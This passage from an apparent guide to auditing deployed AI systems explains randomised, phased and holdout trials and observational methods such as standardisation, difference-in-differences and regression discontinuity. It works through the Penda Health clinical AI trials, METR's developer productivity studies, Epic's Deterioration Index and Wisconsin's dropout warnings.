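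An organisation that has already decided to give everybody the system can still randomise the order. Suppose Penda introduced the tool at four randomly chosen clinics a month. Until the last four joined, the clinics still waiting would serve as the comparison group. Managers tend to accept this design more readily because every clinic eventually gets the tool, and the random order stops them from starting with the most enthusiastic clinics. However, more clinics use the tool as time passes, so the effect of a malaria season or a new drug supplier could be mistaken for the tool's. The analysis therefore has to compare clinics with and without the tool in the same month. Once the last clinics have joined, no comparison group remains, so a phased introduction suits outcomes that appear within weeks.

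For slower outcomes, the organisation can keep a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group that stays off the system, or on its old version, after everyone else has received the system or its update. A long-running holdout can reveal benefits that fade as the novelty wears off, harms that build up slowly, and the combined effect of many small updates. But if the system works, people in the holdout miss out on its benefits, so the organisation should decide in advance what evidence would justify ending it.

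Keeping the holdout small limits that drawback but makes the comparison less precise. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year. If 2% of visits ended badly, an even split of one year's visits would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.12 percentage points. A 5% holdout would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 points. Both figures assume that visits are independent, so they are too low when the same clinician sees many patients.

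### The Penda Health trial

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Agweyu and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to a medical record with AI Consult and 51 to the same record with the tool switched off. Between 22 April and 16 July 2025, these officers saw 9,691 patients who took part.

The tool ran automatically as the officers typed. It showed green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for critical ones, with advice that the officers could accept or ignore. Neither the patients nor the research assistants who phoned them 3 and 14 days later knew which group the clinician was in.

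The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It covered patients returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems ranging from a missed diagnosis to death. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed each reported event without knowing which group the clinician was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjusting for clinic and clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds of failure are failures divided by non-failures, and an odds ratio below 1 favours the tool. Since the interval includes 1, the trial didn't establish that the tool raised or lowered the odds of failure.

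The officers' notes did improve. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits, and with the tool, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But the record system let officers copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the better-rated text may have come from GPT-4o. Prescribing, which is closer to what patients receive, showed no clear change. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, although that comparison included only 315 people.

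Officers also often disregarded good advice. The panel judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The trial therefore measured the effect of having the tool available rather than the effect of following its advice. This was more useful to Penda, which couldn't assume that officers would start following every alert.

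### The earlier study in the same clinics

The trial's result looks disappointing compared with the one Penda had reported a year earlier. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the written record. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

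The two studies mostly agree on comparable measures. Both found better records with the tool, and neither found a clear difference in how patients fared. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients with the tool said they weren't feeling better after about a week, compared with 4.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Patients' reports were also an imperfect measure of good care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care outside Penda (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), so a clinician who stopped prescribing unnecessary antibiotics could look worse on that measure.

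The error ratings have weaknesses too. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. The 16% is an estimate of errors visible in the notes, and these weaknesses don't show that it is wrong.

The tool's effect also depended on how actively Penda encouraged clinicians to use it. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, and the interval included no effect. Penda then appointed peer champions, coached individuals and told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed near 40% in the comparison group. Korom and colleagues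 could measure the comparison group's share because they also ran the tool for that group, recording alerts that nobody saw. An auditor who reports only the average effect of the tool would miss that the coaching was part of what Penda tested.

The earlier study may even have weakened the later trial, which began four days after the study ended on 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid triggering many red alerts, and the share of visits that triggered one at the outset fell from 45% to 35%. If the trial's random assignment ignored the earlier one, roughly half of its comparison group would have just spent weeks with the tool. Any habits they kept would have made the two groups more alike. This is an inference from the dates, but it is a good reason to run the randomised comparison before anyone has used the system.

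### When crude and adjusted results disagree

Two public accounts of the Penda trial seem to describe different results because one uses an adjusted estimate and the other uses raw counts. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a statistically non-significant 23% decrease in treatment failures, based on the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates as 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, a slight increase. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 1.08.

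The most likely reason is that the two groups worked in different clinics. Agweyu and colleagues don't give this explanation, but their table of patient characteristics makes it plausible. The Zimmerman clinic accounted for 23% of patients in the group with the tool and 8.6% in the group without it. The Pipeline clinic accounted for 1.9% and 13%. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman fail treatment more often for other reasons, the group with the tool starts at a disadvantage.

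An invented example with two clinics shows how the direction can reverse.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 failures in 3,000 patients (3.0%) | 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 failures in 1,000 patients (0.8%) | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 failures in 4,000 patients (2.45%) | 70 in 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool reduces failures at each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher among patients it is used for because most of them attend Clinic A, where failures are common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

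Random assignment doesn't rule this out when there are only 103 units to assign. Clinic mix may not be the whole explanation, because the model also adjusted for individual officers. A few busy officers with many failures would count for less in the adjusted result than in the raw totals. A table of failures by clinic and group would show how much each factor matters.

The adjusted estimate is probably the better guide, because clinics differ and the trial's design called for an analysis that allowed for this. It amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker support than it sounds. The result also deserves less confidence because adjustment changed its direction.

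An auditor can prevent much of the problem by drawing lots separately within each clinic. Penda did this in its earlier study, and the groups were spread more evenly, though not perfectly, across its regions. Agweyu and colleagues describe drawing lots in blocks of four, six or eight officers, but don't mention doing so within each clinic.

### Patients missing from the count

In the group with the tool, 61 patients (1.2%) were lost to follow-up, compared with 29 (0.6%) in the other group. Most researchers would consider these rates excellent, but the comparison is between only 102 failures and 94, so the missing patients could greatly affect the result.

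The simplest check is to assume the most extreme outcomes for the missing patients in each direction. If all 61 missing patients with the tool had failed treatment and none of the 29 without it had, the failure rates would be 3.4% with the tool and 2.0% without it. If the reverse were true, the rates would be 2.1% and 2.6%. The crude difference could therefore range from 1.4 percentage points against the tool to 0.5 points in its favour.

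Neither extreme is believable. If 10% of the missing patients in each group had failed, about five times the usual rate, the overall rates would be 2.3% and 2.1%, almost the same as reported. The missing patients would change the conclusion only if those with the tool had fared very differently from those without it. Patients and callers didn't know who was in which group, so the tool seems unlikely to have made people harder to reach. Still, 61 against 29 is a larger gap than chance would usually produce, and the uneven mix of clinics may explain this too.

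Agweyu and colleagues also left out 254 patients, more than the 196 who failed treatment. In the trial's flow diagram, they describe these as patients who saw several officers from the same group. Elsewhere, they attribute the exclusions to possible mix-ups over who had access to the tool, but they say in their methods that the main analysis kept patients affected by such mix-ups. The exclusions were split almost evenly between the two groups (130 and 124), but patients who need a second clinician may be sicker than average. An auditor should ask for the results with these patients included.

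### How many patients a trial needs

The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of people required in each group, or arm:

n per arm = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates expected without and with the system. The number 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. To detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.8%, each arm needs about 73,000 patients, since the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0177 = 0.0373 and the squared difference is 0.000004.

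The formula assumes that each patient's result is independent of the others. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each additional one provides less new information. To correct for this, the auditor multiplies the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the average number of patients per clinician and r is the intracluster correlation. This is the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between clinicians. It is 0 if it makes no difference which clinician a patient sees, and 1 if all of a clinician's patients have the same result.

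Agweyu and colleagues planned for about 90 patients per officer and a correction of 1.5, which implies a correlation r of about 0.0056. Even this small correlation raises the required sample by half, because the formula multiplies it by 89. The table uses the same correction for three possible effects.

| Fall in failure rate | Patients per arm before clustering | Patients in both arms with clustering |
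|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 32,300 |
| 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,100 | 219,000 |

The researchers designed the trial to detect the effect in the first row, a halving of the failure rate. They aimed for 9,000 patients, which allowed for 10% dropping out. Halving the failure rate is a lot to expect from a tool that advises clinicians who often ignore it, in clinics where many patients would recover anyway. The adjusted estimate is closer to the second row, which would have required more than three times as many patients.

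Recruiting more patients from the same officers wouldn't have solved the problem. The correction grows with m, so the effective sample size levels off at the number of officers divided by r, which for 103 officers is about 18,000 independent patients. A trial with 90 patients per officer would need about 2,400 officers to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. Randomising the 16 clinics instead of the officers would have raised m to about 580. If r were the same between clinics as between officers, the correction would have been 4.3.

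Detecting a change in deaths and hospital stays would also take a very large trial. The formula gives about 55,000 patients per arm to detect a fall from 0.4% to 0.3%, before adjusting for clustering. Simulations for the Penda trial similarly suggested that it would take more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that about 139,000 people would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. The researchers and their partners decided not to extend the trial.

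### "No difference found" and "shown to be safe"

The university's announcement and the summary of the published trial both describe the tool as safe. Agweyu and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, warning that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm and that observing no difference is not evidence that care with the tool is equally safe.

Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital. The adjusted odds ratio is again 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.30 to 1.94. This supports the warning, because the data are compatible with both a large reduction in these events and almost twice as many. Given the comparison group's rate, the upper end would mean about three extra deaths or hospital stays per 1,000 patients.

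Reviewers judged that none of the serious events among the 4,693 patients resulted from the tool, but it could still carry some risk. When a study observes no cases among n people, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n, which here is about one in 1,600. At that rate, the tool would harm about 250 people a year over 400,000 annual visits. The calculation assumes that reviewers would recognise every harm the tool caused, including a diagnosis that a clinician missed because the screen showed green.

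To show that a system is safe enough, a trial needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in harm that people would accept in return for the system's benefits. Researchers set this margin before they see any data, and claim safety only if the whole confidence interval stays below it. The Penda trial had no such margin, and choosing one after seeing the results would prove little. If it had set a limit of five extra treatment failures per 1,000 patients, the tool would have passed on that outcome, because the adjusted interval ended at one extra failure per 1,000. For deaths and hospital stays, a limit of one extra event per 1,000 would have been reasonable, and the tool would have exceeded it.

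### What an average cannot reveal about harm

A trial estimates how many patients treatment would fail with the tool and how many it would fail without it. Even with millions of patients and no missing data, it can't determine whether these are the same patients, because nobody can observe both outcomes for one person. The trial therefore can't establish how many patients the tool harmed.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, works out what a trial can establish about the share of people made worse off. In the Penda trial, a harmed patient is one who would have recovered without the tool but fails treatment with it. Let f₀ be the failure rate without the tool and f₁ the rate with it. With no other information about the patients, the *bounds* on the share harmed are

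- lowest possible share: f₁ − f₀, or zero if that is negative
- highest possible share: f₁ or 1 − f₀, whichever is smaller

With the trial's crude rates of 2.0% and 2.2%, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.2%. The table gives the two extremes for 1,000 patients, ignoring sampling error.

| | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| Fail only with the tool (harmed) | 2 | 22 |
| Fail only without the tool (helped) | 0 | 20 |
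| Fail either way | 20 | 0 |
| Recover either way | 978 | 958 |
| **Total failures with the tool** | **22** | **22** |
| **Total failures without the tool** | **20** | **20** |

The tool might barely affect anybody, or it might rescue 20 patients and harm 22 different ones, and the trial's data would look identical. A larger sample would only make the 2.0% and 2.2% estimates more precise. Even if the tool really cut failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, it could still have harmed up to 1.5% of patients while helping 2.0%.

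Knowing more about the patients can narrow the bounds. Kallus calculates them separately for each identifiable type of patient and then averages them. For example, half the patients might be children, whose failure rate rises from 2.0% to 3.0% with the tool, while the rate for adults falls from 2.0% to 1.4%. The overall rates are still 2.0% and 2.2%, but at least 1% of the children must have been harmed, so the lower bound rises from 0.2% to 0.5% of all patients. The upper bound is harder to reduce when failures are rare. It stays at 2.2% unless the auditor can identify patients who are more likely than not to fail. The Penda researchers found no evidence that the tool's effect differed by age or between the other patient groups they examined, though they had few failures from which to detect a difference.

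Reviewing individual cases can reveal ways a tool causes harm that the averages don't show, and an auditor can then look for them in the remaining records. In Penda's earlier study, reviewers went through 12 safety reports and found none in which the tool's advice had created a new risk. They also found that a young adult with chest pain had died in the comparison group, and that the silent version of the tool had raised several red alerts for that patient. Such reviews depend on staff reporting the cases and on experts judging what would have happened otherwise.

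### When nobody will work without the system

All of these designs need people willing to go without the system, and in software development such people have become hard to find. METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a successful trial in early 2025 but was struggling to repeat it within months.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each one. Because they listed the tasks before the toss, they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting a job into smaller pieces. They earned $150 an hour and recorded how long each task took.

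Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. The result applies to early-2025 tools and to people who knew their projects extremely well. For an auditor, the gap of about 40 percentage points between belief and measurement matters more than the slowdown itself, because a survey of these programmers would have shown a speedup.

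METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, METR considered the results unreliable (METR, 2026). A growing share of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% admitted to withholding tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

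One participant described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Leaving out such tasks can make a trial understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a programmer has six ordinary tasks that take ten hours each without AI and nine with it, and four tasks that take 20 hours each without AI and two with it. Using AI on all ten reduces the total from 140 hours to 62, a saving of 56%. If the programmer submits only the six ordinary tasks, the measured saving is 10%, even if the coin toss works perfectly, because the tasks on which AI helps most are never randomized.

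The trial's estimated time savings were 18% for the returning programmers (from 38% less time to 9% more) and 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true savings are probably larger, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much larger. Task times were also hard to measure, because some programmers worked on a second task while an AI agent did the first and couldn't say how long either had taken.

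Each alternative METR is considering has a drawback. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept random assignment, but they are expensive and leave less time for slow effects to appear. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop participants from choosing tasks, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Randomising programmers instead of tasks would also remove the incentive to hold tasks back. However, programmers would have more reason to refuse if they might have to give up AI for all their tasks instead of half, and having fewer randomised units would reduce statistical power.

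How much people would demand to work without AI is uncertain. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay and an AI model had estimated the salaries. It also expects randomised trials to become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

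An auditor can avoid some of this by creating the holdout before the system's first release, while working without it is still normal. If the system is already in use, the auditor should at least ask participants to list every task or case before random assignment, including those they would rather keep out, so that the auditor can report how many were excluded. Another option is to randomise between the current version of the system and a new one. Few people will refuse that, but the trial then measures only what the new version adds, not the effect of having the system at all.

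## Comparing without random assignment

Organisations often ask for an audit only after everyone meant to get the system has it, when it is too late to assign it at random. The auditor then has to compare groups that doctors, managers or the system itself selected, and adjust for whatever confounders were recorded.

### Standardising for severity

At an invented hospital, doctors used an AI tool on 800 of 1,000 severe cases and 200 of 1,000 mild ones.

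| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 160 deaths in 800 patients (20%) | 50 in 200 (25%) |
| Mild cases | 8 in 200 (4%) | 40 in 800 (5%) |
| All cases | 168 in 1,000 (16.8%) | 90 in 1,000 (9.0%) |

As in the two-clinic example, the overall rates reverse the result within each category, here because doctors saved the tool for the sickest patients. Standardisation corrects this by giving both groups the same mix of cases:

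standardised rate = sum over categories of (category's share of all patients) × (death rate in that category)

Half of the 2,000 patients were severe cases, so the standardised death rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 4% = 12% with the tool and 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 5% = 15% without it. Using the tool on everyone rather than on no one would therefore prevent three deaths per 100 patients. An auditor estimating the tool's effect on just the patients who had it would use their mix of cases instead, which was 80% severe. Their death rate was 16.8% and would have been 21% without the tool.

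The method requires every category to include both patients for whom doctors used the tool and patients for whom they didn't. If doctors had used it on all the severe cases, the records would not show how such patients fare without it. The method also assumes that, among patients of equal severity, the doctors' choice to use the tool was unrelated to how a patient was likely to fare.

If the hospital hadn't recorded severity, the auditor would have only the bottom row of the table and couldn't distinguish this tool from one that really nearly doubles deaths. More often, hospitals have a rough record of severity. Suppose a triage flag marks 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Standardising by the flag gives death rates of 15.5% with the tool and 10.6% without it. The tool still appears to cause five extra deaths per 100 patients, because the adjustment removes only about a quarter of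 the bias. An auditor who reads that a study "adjusted for severity" should ask how well the records measured it.

### Before and after

Comparing outcomes before and after a launch requires only the organisation's own records. The comparison assumes that outcomes would have stayed the same without the system. An auditor can test this by plotting the outcome over the years before the launch. If it was already rising or falling, it is better to compare the outcome after launch with the level expected from the earlier trend.

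The choice of baseline can change the estimate a lot. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* studied the introduction of a team of specialists who come to the bedside when a ward patient gets worse. Deaths fell from 15.50 to 13.74 per 1,000 discharges, which is 139 fewer deaths than the earlier rate would have produced. But the death rate had been trending upwards over the previous three years, and there were 264 fewer deaths than if that trend had continued. The larger estimate is also less certain, with an interval from 2% to 31% fewer deaths, compared with 4% to 18% for the simple comparison.

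### The Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals

A study in *NEJM AI* in July 2026 applied a before-and-after comparison to the Epic Deterioration Index, an AI warning system that scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of getting dangerously worse. The index comes with Epic's widely used medical records software. Becker's Hospital Review reports that RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, piloted the index at its academic medical centre and then extended it to its ten other hospitals.

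Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports that the software recalculates each score every 15 minutes from 31 items, including vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. When a score passes 60, the rapid response team gets a notification on its mobile devices.

Thomas Nahass, an intensive care physician at RWJBarnabas, and his colleagues studied 23,132 patients with scores above 60. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% before the launch to 18.6% after it. After adjustment for patients' recorded risks, the odds of death fell by 18%. Pennic writes that the study "proved" the alerts drove the reduction, but Cheng (2026) calls the relationship an association in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*.

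Before adjustment, the odds of death fell by 24%, so the adjustment removed about a quarter of the apparent benefit. Patients after the launch were probably a little healthier on the measures the researchers adjusted for, and they may have been healthier in unrecorded ways too. An 18% fall in the odds is smaller than an 18% fall in deaths. It lowers the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, compared with 4.5 before adjustment.

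The table lists other explanations for the fall and what the two news accounts report about each.

| Rival explanation | How it would lower the death rate | What Pennic and Becker's Hospital Review report |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients | Fewer would have died anyway | An adjustment for recorded risks |
| More patients reaching a score of 60 | Milder cases dilute the high-risk group | No count of patients in each period |
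| Deaths already falling | The decline would have continued without the tool | No earlier trend and no comparison hospitals |
| Other changes at the same time | Better staffing or training saves lives | No separate estimate for the alerts |
| Deaths moving elsewhere | More patients leave hospital to die | Deaths in hospital only |

More patients may reach 60 after a launch because the score depends on what staff measure. If nurses check vital signs more often, they will catch brief spikes they used to miss, and the milder cases this adds will lower the death rate, as in the sepsis example. If 1,000 patients passed 60 before the launch and 231 of them died, adding 331 milder cases with a 5% death rate would be enough to produce the fall to 18.6%. An auditor can check for this by counting how many patients per 1,000 admissions passed 60 in each period.

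The rules for sending alerts could create a similar problem. Pennic notes that the software sends no alerts for patients receiving comfort care, most of whom are expected to die. If researchers defined the later group by alerts and the earlier one by scores alone, these patients' deaths would count only in the earlier period. Applying the same exclusions to both groups prevents this.

Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that RWJBarnabas, as well as changing its software, standardised its rapid response teams and made sure a full team was available around the clock. The study of an ordinary rapid response team suggests that such a team can reduce deaths on its own. RWJBarnabas Health says the benefit probably came from the combination of staff education, greater awareness and the alerts. As with Penda's coaching, a hospital that installed only the software couldn't expect the same result.

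Auditors can also check whether the steps between alert and outcome could account for the estimated benefit. Rapid response teams evaluated 37.5% of high-risk patients after the launch, up from 25.3%. If the whole benefit came from these extra evaluations, then for every 100 patients, about 12 more evaluations prevented 3.3 deaths, or more than one death for every four evaluations. But fewer than one in four high-risk patients died before the launch, so the extra evaluations would have had to reach patients at much higher risk than average and save most of them. More likely, the teams also arrived sooner for patients they would have seen anyway, or something other than the alerts contributed.

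A different score might have worked as well. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, which covered 362,926 patient encounters, the Epic index predicted deterioration less well than NEWS, a simple score that nurses can calculate by hand. At its high-risk threshold, the Epic index gave a median warning of one hour, compared with eight hours for NEWS. The hospitals may have benefited mainly from having any reliable trigger that sent a well-staffed team to the bedside.

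### Difference-in-differences

When some sites start later than others, the auditor can compare changes in outcomes instead of their levels. Suppose the death rate among high-risk patients falls from 23% to 19% at hospitals that have just started using a tool, and from 22% to 20% over the same months at hospitals still waiting for it. The difference-in-differences estimate is (19 − 23) − (20 − 22) = −2 percentage points. The subtraction removes fixed differences between the hospitals and changes that affect them all equally, such as a mild flu season. RWJBarnabas could use this design for its pilot, with the ten waiting hospitals as the comparison.

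The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both sets of hospitals would have changed by the same amount without the tool. Managers can easily violate this assumption by introducing the tool first at the hospitals that are improving fastest. To test this, an auditor can pretend that the tool arrived a year earlier and repeat the calculation on data from before the real launch. An "effect" of −1 point at this false date would mean that the early hospitals were already improving faster. A result near zero is reassuring, though a few months of data may be too little to reveal a difference in trends.

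The estimated effect can depend on whether the auditor compares changes in percentage points or in proportions. If the death rate falls from 20% to 15% in hospitals with the tool and from 10% to 7.5% in hospitals without it, the tool appears to have lowered the rate by 2.5 percentage points. But the rate fell by a quarter in both groups, so the proportional comparison shows no effect. Choosing comparison hospitals with similar starting rates avoids most of this problem.

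Hospitals that already have the tool make poor comparisons if its benefit grows over time. Suppose the tool lowers a hospital's death rate by one percentage point in the first year of use and by three points in the second. If hospital B starts a year after hospital A, B improves by one point while A improves by a further two. Comparing the two changes makes the tool look harmful at B, although it helps at both hospitals. The auditor should compare new users only with hospitals that have not yet started using the tool.

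*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* studied a staggered launch at three South Korean hospitals with 164,761 admissions. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% (interval 4% to 35%) and deaths in hospital by 15% (10% to 21%). Because there were only three launches, an unrelated improvement at one hospital around its launch date could account for much of the result, even though the large number of admissions makes the estimate for deaths look very precise.

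### Just above and just below a threshold

Many systems act when a score crosses a fixed threshold. If a hospital's software sends an alert at 65, a patient who scores 65 gets one and a patient who scores 64 does not, although the two are almost equally ill. Regression discontinuity compares the outcomes of people just above a threshold with those of people just below it. It works even when the system acts on everyone above the threshold, but it measures the effect only for people near the threshold.

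The design assumes that everything else affecting the outcome changes smoothly at the threshold. The assumption fails if staff can nudge a score over the line or if another rule uses the same threshold. An auditor can check whether unusually many people score just to one side of the line, and whether people just above and just below it were similar before they were scored. Repeating the analysis at a score where the decision doesn't change should give an effect close to zero. When staff make the decision rather than a score, auditors sometimes use differences in leniency between staff members instead.

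*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) applied the design to the Epic index at one academic hospital. *The Hospitalist* identifies the hospital as Stanford, where the alert threshold was 65. Among 9,938 patients, the alerts reduced the share who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points.

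The design is stronger than a before-and-after comparison, but its outcome measures benefit less well than mortality does. At Stanford, fewer rapid response calls counted as a benefit, while the New Jersey hospitals wanted more of them. If an alert brings a doctor to the bedside early, staff may not need to make a formal call, even if the patient does no better. The Hospitalist also notes that the index was built to predict these same events, along with death, so the outcome isn't separate from the proxy.

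### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses a threshold to study on-time high school graduation, an outcome that clearly matters in itself. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimates each pupil's probability of graduating on time, with a margin of error that is nearly always about 0.03 either way. The system labels a pupil high-risk if the whole range is below 0.785, moderate-risk if the range includes 0.785, and low-risk if the whole range is above it. Pupils with estimates just under about 0.755 are therefore labelled high-risk, while those just over it are labelled moderate-risk.

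The state advises schools to attend to high-risk pupils first. If the system works, pupils who only just get the high-risk label should graduate more often than those who narrowly miss it. The researchers had data from 2013 to 2021 on about 215,000 pupils who had been scored in eighth grade, at around age 13. For the main comparison, they kept pupils whose upper estimate was within 0.01 of the threshold, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. That left 1,888 pupils, fewer than 1% of the total. They then fitted a straight line on each side of the threshold:

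graduation = α + τH + β(u − 0.785) + γ(u − 0.785)H

Here u is the upper end of the pupil's range, and H is 1 for a high-risk label and 0 for a moderate one. The numbers β and γ let the two lines have different slopes. The effect of the label is τ, the gap between the lines at the threshold. The table gives the estimates for different distances from the threshold.

| Change of label | Distance from threshold | Pupils | Change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
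|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high | 0.005 | 952 | +5.7 points | −4.0 to 15.5 |
| Moderate to high | 0.01 (main result) | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |
| Moderate to high | 0.02 | 3,461 | +2.4 points | −2.5 to 7.3 |
| Low to moderate | 0.01 | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |

Perdomo and colleagues found no sign of pupils clustering on one side of the threshold, and pupils on either side had similar attendance, family circumstances and schools. The design looks sound, but it left too few pupils for a precise estimate. The main interval implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the study had 80% power only for effects of about 10 points or more. Since 83% of moderate-risk pupils graduate on time anyway, a 10-point gain would have more than halved the number who don't. The estimate also halves when the analysis includes pupils up to twice as far from the threshold, which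 is a reason not to rely on the 5-point figure, even though the researchers consider their conclusions insensitive to this choice.

A comparison of neighbouring labels can't detect a benefit that reaches every pupil, such as counsellors paying more attention to dropout in general. It can also overstate a school's overall gain. If a counsellor can take only 20 pupils, a pupil who gets the high-risk label may take the place of one who narrowly missed it. The gap between their chances of graduating widens, but the school may end up with no more graduates.

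The researchers also tried a test that doesn't depend on the threshold. If the warnings had changed who graduated, adding a pupil's warning to their other data should improve predictions of graduation. Adding the warnings barely changed the AUC, which was 0.863 with them and 0.862 without. This test is weaker, because the same data nearly always produce the same warning, and it relies on small differences between each year's version of the software.

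### Why accurate predictions brought so little

The software did sort pupils well. About 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, against fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. But as *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out, predicting a pupil's results doesn't improve them unless somebody acts, for instance by providing tutoring. Liu and colleagues report that while the Wisconsin system ran, from 2012 to 2023, the state neither told schools what to do about a score nor systematically recorded what they did. An auditor therefore can't tell whether pupils got help that didn't work or got no help.

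About a third of districts didn't log in during a typical year. The researchers had excluded those districts, so this explains little of the main result. The problem isn't unique to Wisconsin. Perdomo and colleagues cite a randomised trial in 73 Midwestern schools, where an early warning system slightly reduced chronic absence in its first year but had no effect on suspensions or low grades.

Schools may also have learned little new from the scores. The researchers trained one model on everything in the records and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class results and local incomes. Among the 11% of pupils each model ranked as most at risk, the on-time graduation rate was 61% for the full model's group and 68% for the school-level model's group, so both groups needed help. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts, and those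 schools can be identified without individual scores. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that school-level data also give the state a clearer way to act.

The argument for school-level targeting depends on help working equally well for any pupil who isn't already almost certain to graduate. If tutoring works best for the pupils whom only the full model identifies, individual scores are more useful than the comparison suggests. School-level targeting also misses struggling pupils in successful districts. But even on the most favourable reading of the threshold study, the overall gain is small. If every high-risk pupil's chance of graduating rose by 4.8 percentage points, the statewide rate would rise by about half a point, because only 11% of pupils are labelled high-risk.

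### Emulating a trial from records

When there is no threshold to use, an auditor can write down the randomised trial she would ideally run and then imitate it as closely as the records allow. Researchers call this emulating a target trial. The table shows an example for a hospital warning system.

| Element | Ideal trial | Copy from records |
|---|---|---|
| Who enters | Ward patients whose score reaches the alert level | Patients who meet the same rule in both groups |
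| Comparison | Staff receive the alert, or they don't | Hospitals with live alerts and hospitals without them |
| Assignment | A coin toss | Adjustment for recorded differences |
| Start of the clock | The moment of the alert | The moment the score reaches the alert level, whether or not staff know |
| Outcome | Death within 30 days | The same |

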